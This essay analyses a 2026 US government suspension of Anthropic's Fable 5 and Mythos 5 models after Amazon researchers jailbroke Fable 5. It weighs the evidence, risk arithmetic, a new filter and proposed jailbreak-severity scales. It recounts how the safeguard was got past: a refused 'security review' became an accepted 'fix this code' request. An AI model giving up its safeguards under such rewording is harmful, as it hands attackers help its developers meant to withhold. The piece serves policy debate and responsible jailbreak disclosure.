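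The warning is a good argument if no provider can prevent narrow jailbreaks, because a rule requiring withdrawal after any jailbreak would then remove every capable model. The argument from wide deployment is weaker. It bears only on how many people the order disrupted, and it is unclear how many of Anthropic's "hundreds of millions of people" had used Fable 5 in the three days it was available.

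On 30 June Anthropic published more detail. It had tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and many less capable ones found them too, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had left out. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

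### What outsiders said

On 14 June more than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and the number of signatories later passed 100. They argued that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that the order took the best tools from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Many of them work for security companies, which benefit from access to strong models but also have to deal with attacks.

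One signatory, Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, was apparently the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes her account, in which the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 declined to do a security review but complied when asked simply to "fix this code". The researchers then turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs, working by hand in several steps. Moussouris thought this should never have led to an export control.

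thezvi concludes that there was no jailbreak at all, which goes too far. Fable 5 declined a task in one wording and did much the same task in another, so the researchers got past a safeguard. Whether they reached anything dangerous is a separate matter, and on that most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer.

| Claim | Who made it | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak was serious | Sacks | CNAS says it apparently yielded information useful for attacks; Moussouris, who read the paper, disagrees |
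| Weaker models could find the same flaws | Anthropic | The letter's signatories agree, but Amazon's full test material is not public |
| Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model | Sacks | CNAS says that Anthropic did not immediately do either |
| The safeguards are very strong | Anthropic | Government testers agree, but only by Anthropic's account |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents an independent comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, which measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. FAR.AI published it on 29 July, after Anthropic had changed Fable 5's filters, so it could not show how strong the filters were in June or settle the dispute.

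### Was there evidence of serious harm?

The underlying model could plausibly contribute to mass harm. Its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, had taken over simulated company networks and completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system. The government needed to show that the jailbreak gave the public access to abilities like these. Finding known or planted flaws in code supplied by a researcher falls far short of disabling a power grid.

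A defender of the order could answer that it doesn't matter how little the bypass produced. thezvi compares it to a bear that leaves its cage and eats two flowers. Nobody would be reassured that it ate only flowers, because the bear got out. This reply is fair when a bypass shows that the safeguards are generally weak, so it matters how surprising the bypass was.

Suppose officials had started with a 10 per cent suspicion that Fable 5's safeguards were badly flawed, and that badly flawed safeguards would let this technique through 95 per cent of the time. If sound safeguards would also let it through 80 per cent of the time, because repairing code is ordinary work, the suspicion should rise only to

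(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 12 per cent.

If sound safeguards would allow such a bypass only 10 per cent of the time, the suspicion should rise to 51 per cent. Fable 5 refused the first request, which suggests that Anthropic meant to block this kind of work and makes the bypass somewhat surprising. Anthropic replies that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and that the bypass worked only on those. If so, the first figure is closer to the truth.

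thezvi proposes an experiment that would have settled the matter. Take real, unpatched code with a flaw that Mythos could exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Ask someone who doesn't know where the flaw is to attack the code using Fable 5 and the Amazon technique, and compare the result with attempts using the other two models. If Fable 5 did no better, the bear was still in its cage. A government with access to both models could have run this test within days, but it has published no such result. Officials may have had secret intelligence about foreign users, which would be a separate reason for concern, but Lutnick's letter contained none that the reporters who saw it described.

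The lack of any reported attack in those three days does not help Anthropic's case either. By the method behind the rule of three, three days without a disaster show with 95 per cent confidence only that the daily chance of one is below 63 per cent.

### The baseline and the substitutes

Sacks judged Fable 5 by what it could do with no guardrails, while Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it let people do beyond what models already on sale allowed, including models from OpenAI and Moonshot as well as its own. Anthropic's baseline is better for a decision about a single model.

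However, the tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, not the harder task of searching a large program for flaws. Anthropic's evidence therefore supports the claim that Amazon's demonstration was unremarkable, but not the broader claim that a jailbroken Fable 5 would be no more useful to an attacker than GPT-5.5.

Plenty of other models had the demonstrated ability. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout the suspension. If the weights of Kimi K2.7 are public, like those of K2.6 and K3, no order could have removed it from use. If the government had really feared this ability, it would have had to act against all of these models, but it acted against none of them.

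### Whether the measure fitted the danger

The order restricted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have left Fable 5 running for every American, including criminals, with the jailbreak still open. The order stopped American criminals only because the company had no such check. thezvi, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that officials intended to force a complete withdrawal. If so, they used an export rule for a purpose it does not provide for. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A company that adds these controls would make the next such order less effective against domestic attackers.

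The legal basis was also uncertain. The department relied on a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 law, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Other experts pointed out that the export regulations do not control remote access, which is how people use a hosted model. The weights of Fable 5 never left Anthropic's control.

The order did badly by the tests of a well-made order. Lutnick set out how to apply for a licence, but the requirement applied "until further notice", with no stated condition for ending it. Sacks gave a condition, that Anthropic fix the jailbreak, but he did so in a social media post. The government had also quarrelled with Anthropic earlier in the year, putting it on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. thezvi's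 *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* quotes Dean Ball, who couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about security.

Officials had the milder option of asking Anthropic for a fix, and by Sacks's account they tried it first. Amodei reportedly refused, but it is hard to judge how reasonable that was. Reuters' source dates the government's contact with the company to 12 June, the day of the order. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had a few hours to fix a problem that then took it more than two weeks, so the request was in effect to take the model down. thezvi, who thinks the government's evidence was worthless, still believes Anthropic should have agreed to do so. A voluntary pause of Fable 5 alone would have given both sides time to run a proper test and kept Mythos 5 available.

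The inclusion of Mythos 5 is the hardest part of the suspension to justify. The reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5's filters, while Mythos 5 was available only to vetted organisations that were meant to have access to its hacking abilities. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He could have put the same exemption in the first letter. thezvi reports that the British prime minister asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies, and that the administration refused. The refusal threatened to shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

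### What the order prevented and what people lost

Both models were hosted, so the suspension left no copies in use. But the order prevented almost nothing if attackers wanted only what Amazon had demonstrated, because they could get it elsewhere. It may have prevented some harm if somebody was close to a much broader jailbreak. Nobody had reported a universal one by 30 June, but testers were still looking. Even if somebody was close, a 19-day suspension could remove at most about 5 per cent of the year's expected harm, because it covered only that share of the year.

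The order's lasting effects may have been more useful. Anthropic built a new filter, promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and set up a round-the-clock team to watch for reported jailbreaks. The company says it had already worked with officials for ten weeks, so some of this would probably have happened anyway.

Ordinary users lost fairly little, because they had had only three days to come to rely on Fable 5 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. If 20 million people each valued it at $5 a month more than the next best model, they lost about $63 million over 19 days. By the break-even formula, that loss would be justified if the suspension reduced the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by about six in a million. This is the strongest argument for the order, since such a low threshold might justify a short suspension on fairly thin evidence. But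 there has to be some evidence that the suspension reduced the risk, and good substitutes could make the reduction zero.

Defenders probably lost more. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director quoted by thezvi, said that companies were using Mythos to find weaknesses and test their defences, and that the halt further reduced the time they had left to do so. If open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, two weeks without Mythos 5 used up 7 to 12 per cent of the defenders' head start, unless they could fall back on Mythos Preview. Some partners waited longer because Anthropic was still negotiating their access on 30 June. These delays could have raised the chance of a successful attack, and the $63 million figure does not include that added risk.

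On the public evidence, pausing Fable 5 for a few days while the government tested the jailbreak would have been defensible, but a 19-day suspension that also covered Mythos 5 seems hard to defend unless officials knew something serious that they have not disclosed.

### The new filter

Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has given no figure for these false alarms, but even a low rate matters because harmless requests are so much more common. Suppose that 100 requests in a million use the technique, and that the classifier catches 99 of them but also stops 1 per cent of the rest. It would then block about 10,000 harmless requests, roughly 100 for each request it correctly blocked.

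This filter may prevent too few serious attacks to justify its false alarms. When it blocks a request, Anthropic's system sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that, by Anthropic's own tests, could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. The user therefore loses the better model, while an attacker who wanted only that help can probably still get it from Anthropic. The filter makes more sense as protection against variants of the technique that might have given attackers access to Fable 5's stronger abilities.

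### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in hacking, with five levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things:

1. Capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
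2. Breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on.
3. Ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
4. Discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak that led to the suspension would probably be rated CJS-0. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and the first criterion is essentially the argument it had made against the order.

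The criterion is still reasonable for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. When a developer receives dozens of reports, a jailbreak that gives attackers something new deserves attention before one that repeats what a free tool does. Anthropic applies the same idea to Fable 5's filters, which are meant to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, and to let it find the rest so that defenders can repair them.

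"Already available" is a difficult standard because what is available changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. The lower score is good news in this example, since defenders have caught up.

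But the gain would also fall to zero if a rival released an equally capable model with no safeguards. Attackers would then be better equipped than before, yet the score would fall just as it did for Log4Shell. Two models with the same dangerous jailbreak could each score zero because of the other, as in Parfit's case of the two gunmen. A zero alone therefore doesn't show whether the danger has passed or spread. The score measures how urgently one company should fix one jailbreak. A government that used it to judge whether the ability is safe would wrongly treat the ability's availability as a reason to permit it.

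Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* describes its aim as a common method for all developers. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it closely resembles Anthropic's draft, though it is not certain that Anthropic contributed to it. It has the same four components, each scored from zero to three. Capability gain now sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so the availability test remains central. The Forum advises against relying on this version yet, and is taking comments until 21 December.

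The Forum adds that a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and that developers should still deal with it through their ordinary policies. Still, under this rule, the least careful developer can lower the rating of everyone else's jailbreaks. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic may add little, partly because other models with fewer safeguards would do the same. A second rating against a fixed date, like the 2023 baseline in Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, would show when other models had lowered a rating.

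Better ratings would also require better ways to report jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions the Fable 5 case in arguing that outside researchers need effective reporting channels. Anthropic has opened one for Fable 5 through the bug-reporting service HackerOne, where a finding can get a technical assessment before it reaches a cabinet secretary.
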